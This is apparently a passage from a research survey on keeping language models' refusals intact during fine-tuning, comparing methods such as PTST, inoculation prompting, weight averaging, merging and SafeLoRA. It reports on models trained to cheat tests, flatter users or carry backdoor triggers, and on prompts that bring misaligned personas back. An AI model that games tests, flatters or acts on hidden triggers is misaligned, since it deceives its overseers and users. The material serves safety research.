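Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and this version of Mistral date from 2023. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea on three small models from 2024. They removed the chat markers from the training examples, which came from Dolly, and restored them when using the models, with no safety prompt. Each cell gives the attack success rate (ASR) on SORRY-Bench, the ASR on HarmBench, and the word overlap with reference answers to everyday instructions.

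| Model | Before fine-tuning | Trained without markers | Trained with markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7% / 12.2% / 19.8 | 27.1% / 12.2% / 24.3 | 28.7% / 22.5% / 29.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.0% / 11.6% / 22.4 | 28.7% / 20.4% / 23.7 | 53.2% / 13.3% / 30.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.3% / 17.7% / 22.5 | 35.2% / 17.8% / 23.9 | 41.7% / 31.9% / 29.2 |

Training without the markers preserved refusals better in five of the six comparisons, all except Gemma on HarmBench. But it also reduced the task gain by about half for Llama and about four-fifths for Gemma and Qwen. Much of the apparent protection may be there only because the training had little effect once the markers were restored.

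The team's measurements of internal states fit that reading as well as the team's own, which is that the markers are closely tied to refusal. The measurements come from a second experiment, in which each model also learned to match a larger model's predictions. The direction that separates harmful from harmless requests was almost unchanged after training without markers (a cosine similarity of 0.97 to 0.99 with the original), but it changed more after training with them (0.53 to 0.75). Using the markers in half of the examples recovered nearly all of the task gain, but Gemma's ASR on SORRY-Bench was 38.9%, compared with 19.2% with no markers and 51.4% with markers throughout.

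### Asking for the unwanted trait

PTST leaves a safety instruction out of training so that it still works when the model is in use. Inoculation prompting instead trains the model with a prompt that asks for a trait the developer does not want. Once that prompt is removed, the model shows less of the trait. Two teams came up with the idea separately in 2025.

Suppose a model gives the first token of a Spanish answer a probability p of 0.001. Training on that answer raises the token's raw score in proportion to 1 − p, or 0.999. If the prompt already tells the model to speak Spanish, p might be 0.9, so the increase is proportional to only 0.1. The model can then fit the data without becoming more inclined to speak Spanish in general.

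In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) rewrote GSM8K's answers in Spanish and in capital letters, then trained GPT-4.1 on them with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish." After training, when they removed the prompt, the model answered everyday questions in English but still often used capitals. The effect depended heavily on the prompt's meaning. In training on insecure code, a prompt that mentioned subtle errors prevented emergent misalignment, while a similarly worded prompt that did not mention them failed to prevent it.

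Training with a more general prompt, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour in each. One dataset contained only unpopular artistic tastes, so the method can work on data with no harmful content. Tan and colleagues also trained a model to misbehave when a secret trigger appeared. A training prompt that mentioned "an unusual token" largely disabled the trigger, even though it did not identify the token or the poisoned examples.

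In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) designed the method for training data that reward the wrong behavior. In one experiment, every example was a program written to pass one visible test and fail on other inputs. When the researchers asked for such programs in the training prompt, a base version of Qwen2-7B wrote correct programs more often and cheated less than after ordinary training. The method also reduced flattery, abusive replies and reliance on a misleading shortcut in rating restaurant reviews.

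In most of these tests, inoculation beat a version of PTST that added a corrective instruction only in use, but this doesn't mean it preserves refusals better. PTST relies on good behaviour that the model already has, and two of the four experiments began from a base model with no safety training to preserve. Inoculation also made Qwen2.5-7B more willing to follow harmful instructions after training on the cheating programs, though it made two other models slightly less willing.

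Inoculation is harder to apply to benign fine-tuning because it requires the developer to describe the unwanted trait in advance. Helpful answers about recipes, for example, are what the developer wants, and the damage appears only on other requests. When Vennemeyer and colleagues compared training objectives, inoculation had no clear advantage on harmless professional questions.

Good alignment can also make this method harder to use. Wichers and colleagues found that the prompts that best elicited a trait before training usually suppressed it best afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. But *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts meant to elicit harmful advice often elicited none, possibly because the model refused. Asking the model to play a villainous adviser worked better.

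### When users remove the safety prompt

PTST offers much less protection when a model's weights are published, because the publisher cannot place the safety prompt before every request, as a company running its own chatbot can. In the Llama 2 experiments, removing the safety prompt from the PTST model brought its ASR back to 11.00%, while the model trained with the safety prompt had an ASR of 6.83% without it. PTST was therefore the worse choice for users who drop the prompt.

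A deployed model's safety can depend heavily on its system prompt. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-weight cybersecurity model from Cisco that gave unsafe answers to 45.75% of HarmBench requests with no system prompt and 7.00% with one. Adding Llama Guard to screen requests and answers reduced this to 1.75%. The report does not compare training prompts, so it supports only the second half of PTST.

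Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) reversed PTST in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, because users of open models may not include a safety prompt. They trained VibeThinker-3B, a small open reasoning model, with a safety prompt and tested it without one. Their training rewards refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones, and the prompt makes the model refuse often enough for the training to have refusals to reward. The model became safer even without the prompt. The two results are compatible because a safety prompt can lose its effect when it is followed only by maths answers in training, but the model can learn to refuse if refusals after the prompt are rewarded. Unlike PTST, their method needs harmful prompts and a model to judge the answers.

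### When users bring back the training prompt

Inoculation carries the opposite risk, because a user can restore the bad instruction. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. The trained model behaved well with no system prompt, but gave misaligned answers even under harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The original model did not give misaligned answers under those prompts.

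Another experiment mixed 90 answers matching Hitler's biography with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the trained model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the format of those answers. Inoculation usually cut this to 1% or less, but using the training prompt again raised it to nearly 100%. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters brought the persona back in some runs.

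In experiments with Qwen2.5 models, *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the trait returned most under prompts that put the model in an internal state similar to the one it had in training. Similarity in wording or meaning predicted its return less well, so a filter that blocks paraphrases of the training prompt would probably miss some prompts that bring the trait back.

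Several teams have tried to make the trigger harder to reach:

- Training on the model's own answers helped in some cases. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, and restoring the training prompt made 11.6% of its general answers misaligned when the false answers were its own, compared with 21.6% when another model had written them. The same change helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.
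- *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds the bad instruction only to examples that show the unwanted trait, and gives clean examples neutral or contrary prompts. The developer must know which examples are which.
- *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) adds a second round of training, in which the model learns to give its normal answers even when the bad instruction is present.
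- Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, replace the English instruction with a newly invented token and remove that token before deployment. This worked on cheating in code but failed on flattery and harassment, and the authors concluded that it hides the behaviour instead of deleting it.

An invented token may not hide the behaviour well. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) also used one in its training prompts. Under the default prompt, 21% of the model's answers to questions like those in training were misaligned. This rose to 38% when the system prompt mentioned a sandbox, 43% when it mentioned a simulation and 51% when it mentioned quarantine. English synonyms for the token often had a similar effect.

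## Leaving data and loss alone: training settings and weight averaging

Fine-tuning also depends on settings, such as the learning rate, that are separate from the examples, the prompts and the loss. Developers often copy these settings from somebody else's recipe. If poor settings cause much of the damage to refusals, choosing better ones may be the easiest remedy. Someone who has the weights can also leave the training unchanged and average the fine-tuned weights with the original ones.

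### How far the weights move

Each training step moves the weights against the gradient, over a distance set by the learning rate. AdamW, the usual training algorithm, rescales the gradient so that each weight moves by roughly the learning rate or less per step. The number of steps is

steps = examples × epochs / (batch size × accumulation steps),

an epoch being one pass over the data. With gradient accumulation, the computer adds up the gradients of several batches before it changes any weights. This imitates a larger batch on a chip with too little memory for one.

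Fine-tuning on 14,400 examples from Dolly for one epoch takes 900 steps with a batch size of 16. At a learning rate of 0.00002, a weight can move by about 0.018 if every step pushes it in the same direction. A batch size of 64 reduces the number of steps to 225 and this movement to about 0.0045. Each step also averages over more examples, so the weights follow a less erratic path. But a larger batch over the same number of epochs means less training, so a fair comparison has to add epochs or check that the model still learned the task.

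Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, showed that small changes to a model's weights can remove its refusals. They added random noise to the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat. At a noise level of 0.004 the refusals were gone, while the model's general usefulness declined only slowly. They think of the aligned model as being in a "safety basin", a small region of weights within which refusals hold, and suggest that large or erratic steps move it outside that region.

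### Better settings

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat under different training settings. With Dolly as the training data, the best combination of settings cut ASR on AdvBench from 15.96% to 4.62%. Usefulness rose from 4.46 to 4.89 on MT-Bench, a test in which a language model grades answers to everyday questions from 1 to 10. With Alpaca, ASR fell from 18.46% to 8.08%, but the MT-Bench score also fell, from 4.98 to 4.67.

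Lower learning rates, larger batches and more gradient accumulation all reduced ASR, in this model and in the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B. The team added epochs where these settings slowed learning. At a learning rate of 0.00005, ASR stayed high regardless of the number of epochs, but at a lower rate, more epochs reduced it from 15.56% to 8.56%.

Other evidence on epochs is inconsistent. Fraser and colleagues point out that Qi's team saw slightly fewer harmful answers after five epochs than after one, whereas Lyu's team generally saw more harm with longer training. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026), training small Gemma, Qwen and Llama models for three epochs instead of one often made little difference to their safety when tested in English, and in some of them most of the damage occurred in the first epoch.

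The advice on batch size also needs qualifying. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, trained Qwen2.5-7B for two epochs on chemistry questions, software tools or bar exam questions. They measured nine abilities the model already had, including refusing harmful requests and resisting jailbreaks (prompts written to get round refusals). At low learning rates, small batches taught the task at least as well as large ones, apparently with no extra forgetting. Large batches probably help most when the learning rate is too high, so the learning rate is the setting to lower first.

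### Why ORCA looked harmless

Kim and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ORCA, a set of instructions whose answers include long explanations.

| Training data | Examples | MT-Bench | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 14,400 | 3.88 | 15.96% |
| Alpaca | 49,800 | 4.98 | 18.46% |
| ORCA | 15,000 | 4.83 | 0.0% |
| ORCA | 50,000 | 5.04 | 0.19% |

(The paper gives the Dolly model an MT-Bench score of 3.88 here and 4.46 elsewhere, so differences of half a point shouldn't count for much.)

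Of the three datasets, ORCA was the most similar to a public safety dataset, but its similarity score was only 0.013, compared with 0.005 for Alpaca and 0.002 for Dolly. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a similarity so close to zero can hardly explain the result.

The safety test may explain more, because it only looked for stock phrases, like the test in the early self-distillation experiments. Its list includes "illegal", "unethical" and even "Hello!", and a model that has learned to explain at length is more likely to use one of them. When Lyu and colleagues trained the same Llama model on OpenOrca, an open recreation of ORCA, its ASR on DirectHarm4 was 36.25%. ORCA may well damage safety less than Dolly does, but the zero in the table doesn't justify skipping a safety test.

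The same doubt applies to the gains from better settings, though less strongly. Kim and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the harmfulness of answers from 1 to 5. On Dolly, the average fell from 1.59 to 1.34 with the best settings.

### Averaging during training

Searching for good settings takes many runs, so Kim and colleagues proposed keeping a running average of the weights, called an exponential moving average (EMA):

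θ̄ₜ = m θ̄ₜ₋₁ + (1 − m) θₜ.

Here θₜ is the model in training, θ̄ₜ is the average that the developer will eventually use, and m sets how much of the previous average to keep. The average starts at the aligned model's weights. Suppose one weight starts at 1.00, training raises it by 0.10 per step, and m is 0.25:

| Step | Weight in training | Running average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.25 × 1.000 + 0.75 × 1.10 = 1.075 |
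| 2 | 1.20 | 0.25 × 1.075 + 0.75 × 1.20 = 1.169 |
| 3 | 1.30 | 0.25 × 1.169 + 0.75 × 1.30 = 1.267 |

With m at 0.25, the attack success rate (ASR) after fine-tuning on Dolly was 2.70% and the MT-Bench score was 4.33. With m at 0.01, ASR was 10.19%. With m at 0.4, ASR was zero, but the MT-Bench score fell to 3.29. When the average was updated only every fifth step, ASR was 12.12%.

The formula doesn't easily explain results this good. The team attributes them to the average retaining the original model's safety, but after three steps the original weights make up only 0.25³, or 1.6%, of the average, and after ten steps less than a millionth. From then on, the average trails the trained model by about a third of a step. Either smoothing over the last few steps has a large effect, or the team's program pulled the weights back towards the original more strongly than the published formula does.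 The paper also gives m as 0.1 in one place and 0.25 in another. Developers who want to reproduce the result should check the program as well as the formula.

The table compares EMA against the best training settings and against A-GEM, which uses stored refusals to correct each update. Every model was trained on Dolly. Each cell gives ASR on AdvBench, ASR on WildJailbreak's jailbreak prompts, and the score on that set's harmless prompts, where higher is better.

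| Method | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Phi-3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary settings | 16.0 / 57.5 / 80.5% | 63.5 / 83.1 / 88.6% | 49.0 / 80.0 / 82.9% |
| Best settings | 4.6 / 48.9 / 74.8% | 13.3 / 66.7 / 80.0% | 18.3 / 65.7 / 77.6% |
| A-GEM, with safety data | 0.6 / 43.9 / 67.6% | 2.5 / 54.5 / 78.6% | 4.6 / 49.5 / 76.7% |
| EMA | 2.5 / 37.3 / 80.0% | 3.1 / 70.6 / 87.6% | 1.5 / 49.4 / 78.6% |

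Without any safety data, EMA roughly matched A-GEM on plain harmful requests and did better on harmless ones. Results on jailbreaks were mixed, and more than a third of jailbreaks still worked on every model. Replaying safety examples during training gave Llama-2 an ASR of 4.81% on Dolly and 9.81% on Alpaca, compared with 2.70% and 3.08% for EMA. Penalizing the size of the weight change, which also needs no safety data, had almost no effect (14.42% and 18.46%).

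Kim and colleagues also trained on ten identity-shift examples, which teach the model to be obedient. ASR rose to 45.77% with ordinary settings, but was 0% with either the best settings or EMA. However, ten examples allow very few training steps, and gentle training may have kept the model from learning to be obedient. That is good when the training data is harmful, but the same settings might also keep a model from learning a useful task.

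### Averaging afterwards

Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, average only once, when training is over:

θ_merged = (1 − λ) θ_aligned + λ θ_tuned.

Here the aligned model keeps a fixed share, unlike in the running average. At λ = 0.6, a weight that training moved from 1.00 to 1.30 ends up at 1.18. With LoRA, the tuned weights are W + ΔW and the merged weights are W + λΔW, so merging simply scales down the LoRA update.

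The team fine-tuned three models with LoRA on four harmless tasks, using three random seeds each. They tried values of λ from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the one that did best on held-out task data, without testing safety. The table shows ASR before and after merging on HEx-PHI, Qi and colleagues' set of 330 harmful instructions.

| Task | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.2% | 0.0% | 9.1% |
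| Reasoning | 12.4 → 6.4% | 0.5 → 0.0% | 17.9 → 12.3% |
| Medical conversations | 38.9 → 4.1% | 1.9 → 1.2% | 12.4 → 11.1% |
| Programming | 11.7 → 4.3% | 5.8 → 3.0% | 8.0 → 7.9% |
| Software calls | 3.5 → 2.4% | 0.1 → 0.2% | 8.1 → 9.4% |

Merging lowered ASR in ten of the twelve cases. It raised the task score in nine, and in the other three the score fell by at most 0.003 on a 0-to-1 scale. The benefit was large for Llama, where fine-tuning had done substantial damage, but small for Gemma and Qwen, where it had often done little.

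Choosing λ by task score alone is also risky. On the medical conversations, averaging along a curve instead of a straight line scored slightly higher on the task (0.579 against 0.574) but left Llama's ASR at 24.3% instead of 4.1%. The most likely reason is that the best task score fell at a larger λ. The lower ASR would have been well worth half a point less similarity to the doctors' answers, but a developer who never tested refusals wouldn't have known that the ASRs differed.

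Not every setting meant to restrain training protects refusals. Farn and colleagues tried weight decay, which keeps shrinking the trained weights, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the model during training. On the reasoning task with Llama, both matched plain SFT's accuracy, but the ASR was 30.7% with weight decay and 36.0% with dropout, compared with 12.4% for plain SFT.

### SafeLoRA

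Merging scales down the whole update. SafeLoRA, from Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, alters it only in the layers where it looks dangerous. For each layer, the developer starts from the same kind of difference as in AsFT, between the weights of the aligned model and those of an unaligned one, normally the base model:

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned.

The method then projects the LoRA update ΔW onto V, which means keeping the part of it that lies in the directions V covers:

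ĈΔW, where Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

If the cosine similarity between a layer's update ΔW and its projection is below a threshold τ, the projection replaces the update. Otherwise the layer keeps ΔW.

Computing the inverse is slow, so the team mostly used an approximation, C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. It was about 250 times faster and did slightly better in their tests. Suppose V is a two-by-two matrix with 0.6 and 0.1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the update is (0.1, 0.5). Then C has 0.592 and 0.016 on its diagonal, and the projected update is about (0.059, 0.008). The similarity between the two updates is 0.33, just below the threshold of 0.35 that the team used for dialogue summaries, so SafeLoRA replaces the original update with the projected one, which is about an eighth as long.

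So the approximation can also shrink an update a great deal, and much of its effect may come from shrinking. With the exact formula, if V is square and has full rank, Ĉ is the identity matrix and the projection changes nothing. The matrices that the team adapted in Llama 2 are square, yet the exact version worked nearly as well as the approximation. Rounding errors or a V of less than full rank could explain this, but the idea of a neat "safety subspace" is at best incomplete.

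After fine-tuning on Alpaca, Llama-2-7B-Chat's attack success rate (ASR) was 86.67% with ordinary LoRA and 6.67% with SafeLoRA. Adding safety examples instead left it at 80%, but the team added only ten to about 50,000 task examples. Judging by Pham and colleagues' results, that is far too few to work.

When Llama-2 was fine-tuned on 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 100 harmful examples, SafeLoRA cut its attack success rate (ASR) from 45.45% to 8.79%. It altered about 11% of the layers and reduced word overlap with the reference summaries by less than a point. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SafeLoRA had to change about 35% of the layers and cut ASR from 20.61% to 10.30%. Ten safety examples did slightly better on that model, at 8.48%. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) later found in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that SafeLoRA usually made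 Llama models safer but less accurate, with mixed results on Qwen.

### Protecting refusals or learning less

All of these methods keep the fine-tuned model closer to the original. A model that learned nothing from fine-tuning would still refuse everything the original refused, so a low ASR means little unless the model also learned its task.

The MT-Bench comparison by Kim and colleagues shows that gentler training did not reduce general ability more than harsher training did, but it doesn't show that the model learned as much from Dolly. In tests by Hsu and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 6.31 on MT-Bench before any fine-tuning, while none of the models Kim and colleagues trained on Dolly or Alpaca scored above 5.4. The two teams used different judges, but fine-tuning on such data apparently lowers the score, so a model that learned nothing would look best on both safety and usefulness.

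Joshi and colleagues did measure performance on the fine-tuning task. On the software-tools task, a low learning rate with small batches scored 1.03 points below the best setting but kept 9.27 points more of the older abilities. On chemistry, choosing the settings by task score alone gained another 2.2 points on the task and lost another 7.1 elsewhere. They also repeated the worst case of forgetting reported by Chen and colleagues, in which Llama-3.1-8B was trained on general-knowledge questions. Chen's team had found that lower learning rates reduced accuracy, but Joshi and colleagues found settings at which the model learned as much as it did with reinforcement learning and forgot essentially nothing. This weakens the case that training on other people's answers itself causes forgetting, although their headline figures average refusals with seven other abilities.

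The bar exam questions were harder, and the settings that gained 23.3 points on them lost 9.9 points elsewhere. When Joshi and colleagues allowed a loss of at most three points, plain SFT gained only 7.3, while the self-distillation method that generates new answers throughout training gained 18.5. Training longer didn't close the gap, since the model still learned less from three epochs at a low learning rate than from two at a higher one. When a task requires a big change, gentle settings may therefore protect the model mainly because it only partly learns the task.

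Merging shows a similar pattern. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) tested full merging on GSM8K's maths problems and PubMedQA's questions about medical research. Their own method merges only selected layers with those of a copy of the model trained on safety data. The table shows how much of the task gain full merging gave up and how much of the added harm on DirectHarm4 it removed, calculated from their figures.

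| Model and task | Gain from fine-tuning | Gain given up | Added harm removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, maths | 4.7 points | 31% | 80% |
| Llama-2-7B, medical | 17.4 points | 47% | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 4.4 points | 26% | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical | 4.4 points | 32% | 76% |
| Qwen2-7B, maths | 11.8 points | 7% | 111% |
| Qwen2-7B, medical | 6.0 points | 18% | 108% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 22.4 points | 50% | 56% |
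| Qwen2.5-7B, medical | 5.6 points | 21% | 88% |

Merging always removed a larger share of the harm than of the gain (last two columns), so it protects refusals to some extent rather than only undoing learning. But the margin is narrowest in the two cases where the model had the most to learn. Farn and colleagues saw no such loss of the gain when Qwen2.5 improved by over 40 points on reasoning, perhaps because they chose λ separately for each model and task.

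SafeLoRA passes the same check on harmless dialogue summaries with Llama 2. Word overlap rose from 34% before training to 50.96% with SafeLoRA and 49.57% without it, while ASR was 3.94% with SafeLoRA and 9.70% without it. With Llama 3, SafeLoRA lowered overlap by 1.4 points and changed ASR by only 0.3 points.

Measuring how far the weights move does not seem to be a reliable substitute for testing. Kim and colleagues found that models whose weights had moved further tended to have higher ASRs. But in Joshi and colleagues' experiments, neither the training loss nor any of several measures of that distance distinguished the runs that forgot badly from those that did not.

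### Steps, memory and access

Gentle settings work with ordinary training code but often require more training. In the experiments of Kim and colleagues, an epoch on Dolly took about 45 minutes on two GPUs, and some runs lasted ten epochs, or seven and a half hours. Searching for the settings can take more compute than the final run. Joshi and colleagues tried 21 combinations of learning rate and batch size per task, then developed a shortcut that needs only four. It starts with the smallest batch size, halves the range of learning rates at each step according to how much the model forgot, and tries a larger batch only at the end. On two of the three tasks, it found the same settings as the full search. They could also replace their nine tests with three, one of which was a set of harmful prompts. That test adds no safety labels to the training, but somebody still has to judge the model's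 answers.

The running average needs a second copy of the weights throughout training, as a KL penalty does with full fine-tuning. Merging after full fine-tuning needs the original weights only at the end, and merging after LoRA needs no second copy. SafeLoRA can keep its matrices on disk and load them one layer at a time, but it requires both the base model and the aligned model, and some developers release only the aligned model. Hsu and colleagues got nearly the same results when they replaced the base model with an unaligned one, made by fine-tuning the aligned model on a few harmful examples. This requires harmful data, which SafeLoRA otherwise doesn't need.

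Customers of a hosted service cannot average weights because they never receive them. If they can change only the number of epochs, as on OpenAI's service in 2023, their only setting is the one with the least consistent effect on refusals.

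## What preserving existing behaviour cannot do

Gentle training settings, weight averaging, rewritten answers and mixed-in instruction data all keep a fine-tuned model close to the original in different ways. This is enough for safety only when the original model behaves well and the training data teach nothing harmful. Otherwise the developer needs information that neither the task data nor the original model can supply.

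### When some of the training data are harmful

A training method that uses no safety labels has no information that distinguishes a harmful target answer from a useful one. The aligned model would have given neither answer, and learning either one lowers the ordinary loss. Methods that keep the model close to its existing behaviour should therefore slow the learning of both, and methods that let it learn the task freely also let it learn harmful answers.

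Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, compared eight defences on heavily contaminated data. They gave three chat models extra safety training on 5,000 answers labelled safe in BeaverTails. They then trained each model with LoRA for 20 passes over 1,000 examples, half of them harmful, and repeated every run with three random seeds. Among the defences, Vaccine and Booster change the initial safety training, while SaLoRA removes the part of each later update that lies along a direction computed from safety data. Each cell gives accuracy on GSM8K, then ASR on 700 harmful prompts.

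| Defence | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| After safety training only | 17.0 / 35.0% | 25.0 / 54.6% | 17.5 / 78.6% |
| Plain SFT | 63.3 / 63.7% | 30.0 / 68.1% | 35.5 / 89.4% |
| Vaccine | 37.8 / 69.7% | 22.7 / 68.7% | 14.0 / 84.3% |
| Booster | 42.7 / 71.5% | 59.7 / 61.9% | 34.2 / 90.8% |
| Lisa | 29.0 / 53.2% | 51.7 / 62.2% | 42.7 / 84.8% |
| SaLoRA | 65.5 / 65.6% | 25.8 / 71.0% | 33.3 / 89.5% |
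| SafeGrad | 54.2 / 49.5% | 31.7 / 61.3% | 35.8 / 82.4% |
| SafeLoRA | 13.5 / 35.8% | 25.8 / 50.1% | 17.3 / 77.8% |
| AsFT | 13.8 / 34.8% | 23.5 / 52.9% | 20.5 / 79.6% |
| Chance constraint | 26.7 / 36.0% | 32.5 / 54.8% | 26.8 / 79.4% |

SafeLoRA and AsFT, which use no safety labels during fine-tuning, kept ASR within five points of its level after safety training, but the models learned almost no maths. Even when only 5% of the data was harmful, the smallest model's accuracy was about 15% with either method, compared with 66.5% after plain SFT.

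AsFT had better results when Llama had to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Accuracy rose from 83.0% to 98.2%, and ASR was 80.0%, compared with 91.0% after plain SFT. But Llama had scored 99.5% on this task before the extra safety training, so it only had to recover an old skill.

The chance constraint is Entesari and Fazlyab's own method, and it uses the 5,000 safe answers throughout fine-tuning. Let Δᵢ be the rise in the loss on safe answer i since the safety training. The constraint is meant to let Δᵢ exceed a threshold τ on at most a share α of the answers. A limit on the average rise could miss severe damage to a few answers. If the loss stays the same on 90 answers and rises by 1 on each of ten others, the average rise is 0.1, but each of those ten answers has become 63% less likely.

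Training cannot follow the gradient of a simple count, so the method uses an upper bound on the share of failures:

(1/n) Σ max(1 + β(Δᵢ − τ), 0) ≤ α.

When an ordinary update would exceed this limit, the method makes the smallest correction that keeps the update within it. The main experiments used β = 10, τ = 0.1 and α = 0.05. With these values, the left side is ten times the average of max(Δᵢ, 0), so the average rise can be at most 0.005, counting improvements as zero. In practice, the method therefore worked as a very strict limit on average deterioration, and the experiments provide little evidence on whether counting failures is better.

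It did teach every model more maths than SafeLoRA or AsFT did at a similar ASR, although the smallest model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 11 points between seeds. That model learned twice as much maths with SafeGrad, but its ASR was 13.5 points higher.

The accuracy figures warrant some caution because Llama-3.1-8B scored 18.5% on GSM8K here before any training, compared with 73.4% in the PACT experiments. Entesari and Fazlyab cut answers off after 256 tokens, so some of the apparent learning may have been the model learning to write shorter answers. Their safety training also raised Llama's ASR from 55.3% to 78.6%, perhaps because so many of the "safe" answers in BeaverTails are not refusals.

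### Safety prompts and safety data under contamination

In *SPARD*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested PTST, the label-free strategy of adding a safety prompt when the model is used but not during fine-tuning. They added harmful examples equal to 10% of the task data, using one of four harmful sets at a time. The table gives task accuracy, then ASR, averaged over the four sets. OpenBookQA is a set of science questions.

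| Defence | Qwen2.5-7B, maths | Llama-3.2-3B, maths | Qwen2.5-7B, OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 77.7 / 19.0% | 62.3 / 30.6% | 77.6 / 19.0% |
| Plain SFT | 86.8 / 87.9% | 72.3 / 91.4% | 83.7 / 40.3% |
| PTST | 85.1 / 74.6% | 73.8 / 79.5% | 83.3 / 30.3% |
| 3% safety examples added | 86.3 / 73.6% | 72.2 / 82.0% | 84.2 / 41.7% |
| Lisa | 78.5 / 19.1% | 65.0 / 24.2% | 78.9 / 18.8% |
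| SafeGrad | 85.7 / 30.2% | 64.3 / 71.8% | 83.3 / 20.6% |
| SPARD | 85.8 / 9.5% | 71.2 / 12.1% | 83.3 / 14.5% |

PTST removed only about a fifth of the added harm after maths training and just under half after training on the science questions, much less than it did with harmless data. A safety prompt can restore refusals when training has left the model's refusal behaviour mostly intact, but here the model had been trained to answer harmful requests.

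SPARD uses the same quantity of safety examples as the plain mixture but gives them more control over training. After each step on the task data, it checks the loss L_safe on a safety example. If the loss exceeds a threshold τ, it takes a second step,

θ_new = θ − min[(L_safe − τ)/‖g‖², η] g,

where g is the gradient of L_safe. The fraction is the step that would bring the loss back to τ if the loss were a straight line, and η caps its size. Without the cap, Qwen's ASR after maths training fell further, to 5.0%, but accuracy dropped to 81.9%.

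SPARD also selects its safety examples, favouring ones that resemble something in the training data but differ from one another. The score for choosing two equally relevant examples with similarity s is proportional to 1 − s², which is 0.75 at s = 0.5 and about 0.10 at s = 0.95. Most of the benefit comes from the extra step rather than the selection, since randomly chosen examples already gave an ASR of 15.9% on Qwen's maths run.

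The selection probably benefited from the experiment's design. It matched refusals to training data that included the harmful examples, so it could find refusals to similar requests without anyone labelling the harmful examples. The refusals, the harmful examples and the test prompts also came from the same four collections. The benefit would likely be smaller for a developer whose safety data cover different subjects. The main tests measured attack success rate and task accuracy, so the effect on over-refusal is also unknown.

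Neither study tested rewritten answers or added instruction data. Rewriting might help if the aligned model refuses to rewrite a harmful answer, because its refusal could become the new training target. If the model complies, the harmful content stays in the data, in wording more familiar to the model. Until someone tests this, a developer who suspects contamination needs a detector to remove the harmful examples, or labelled refusals to counteract them. The defences that best combined learning the task with refusing harmful requests, including PACT, all used harmful prompts or safety data.

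Even these measures may fail when a customer deliberately tries to remove safeguards. *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, concluded that current defences against misuse of fine-tuning services were ineffective and called for stronger ones.

### Good advice in the wrong setting

Removing every harmful example from the training data does not guarantee good behaviour, because an answer can be right in one setting and wrong in another. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained models on such answers in settings where they were right, then tested the models in settings where they would be wrong.

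The privacy training set had 1,000 questions about settings where it is good to keep or share data, such as scientific research. One asks whether a wildlife survey should filter out background sounds or keep them for later analysis. The target answer recommends keeping the raw recordings, because faint calls may become identifiable later. The matching test question asks whether a smart-home service should get consent before keeping background sounds from people's homes. Llama-3-8B originally recommended explicit consent. After training, it recommended keeping the raw recordings because they can reveal when people are at home and which appliances they use. It added that the homeowner should control the archive, but no longer recommended getting consent.

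The team repeated the experiment with two other subjects. They used four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the ranges cover all four. A language model judged the answers.

| Training answers | Test questions | Misaligned before | Misaligned after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping and sharing research data | Private data | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Choosing breeding animals by sex | Equal treatment of people | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
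| Factual accounts of fights and dangerous feats | People's physical safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

Standard tests would have missed the problem. On the eight open-ended questions researchers use to detect emergent misalignment, at most 0.8% of the privacy-trained models' answers were misaligned.

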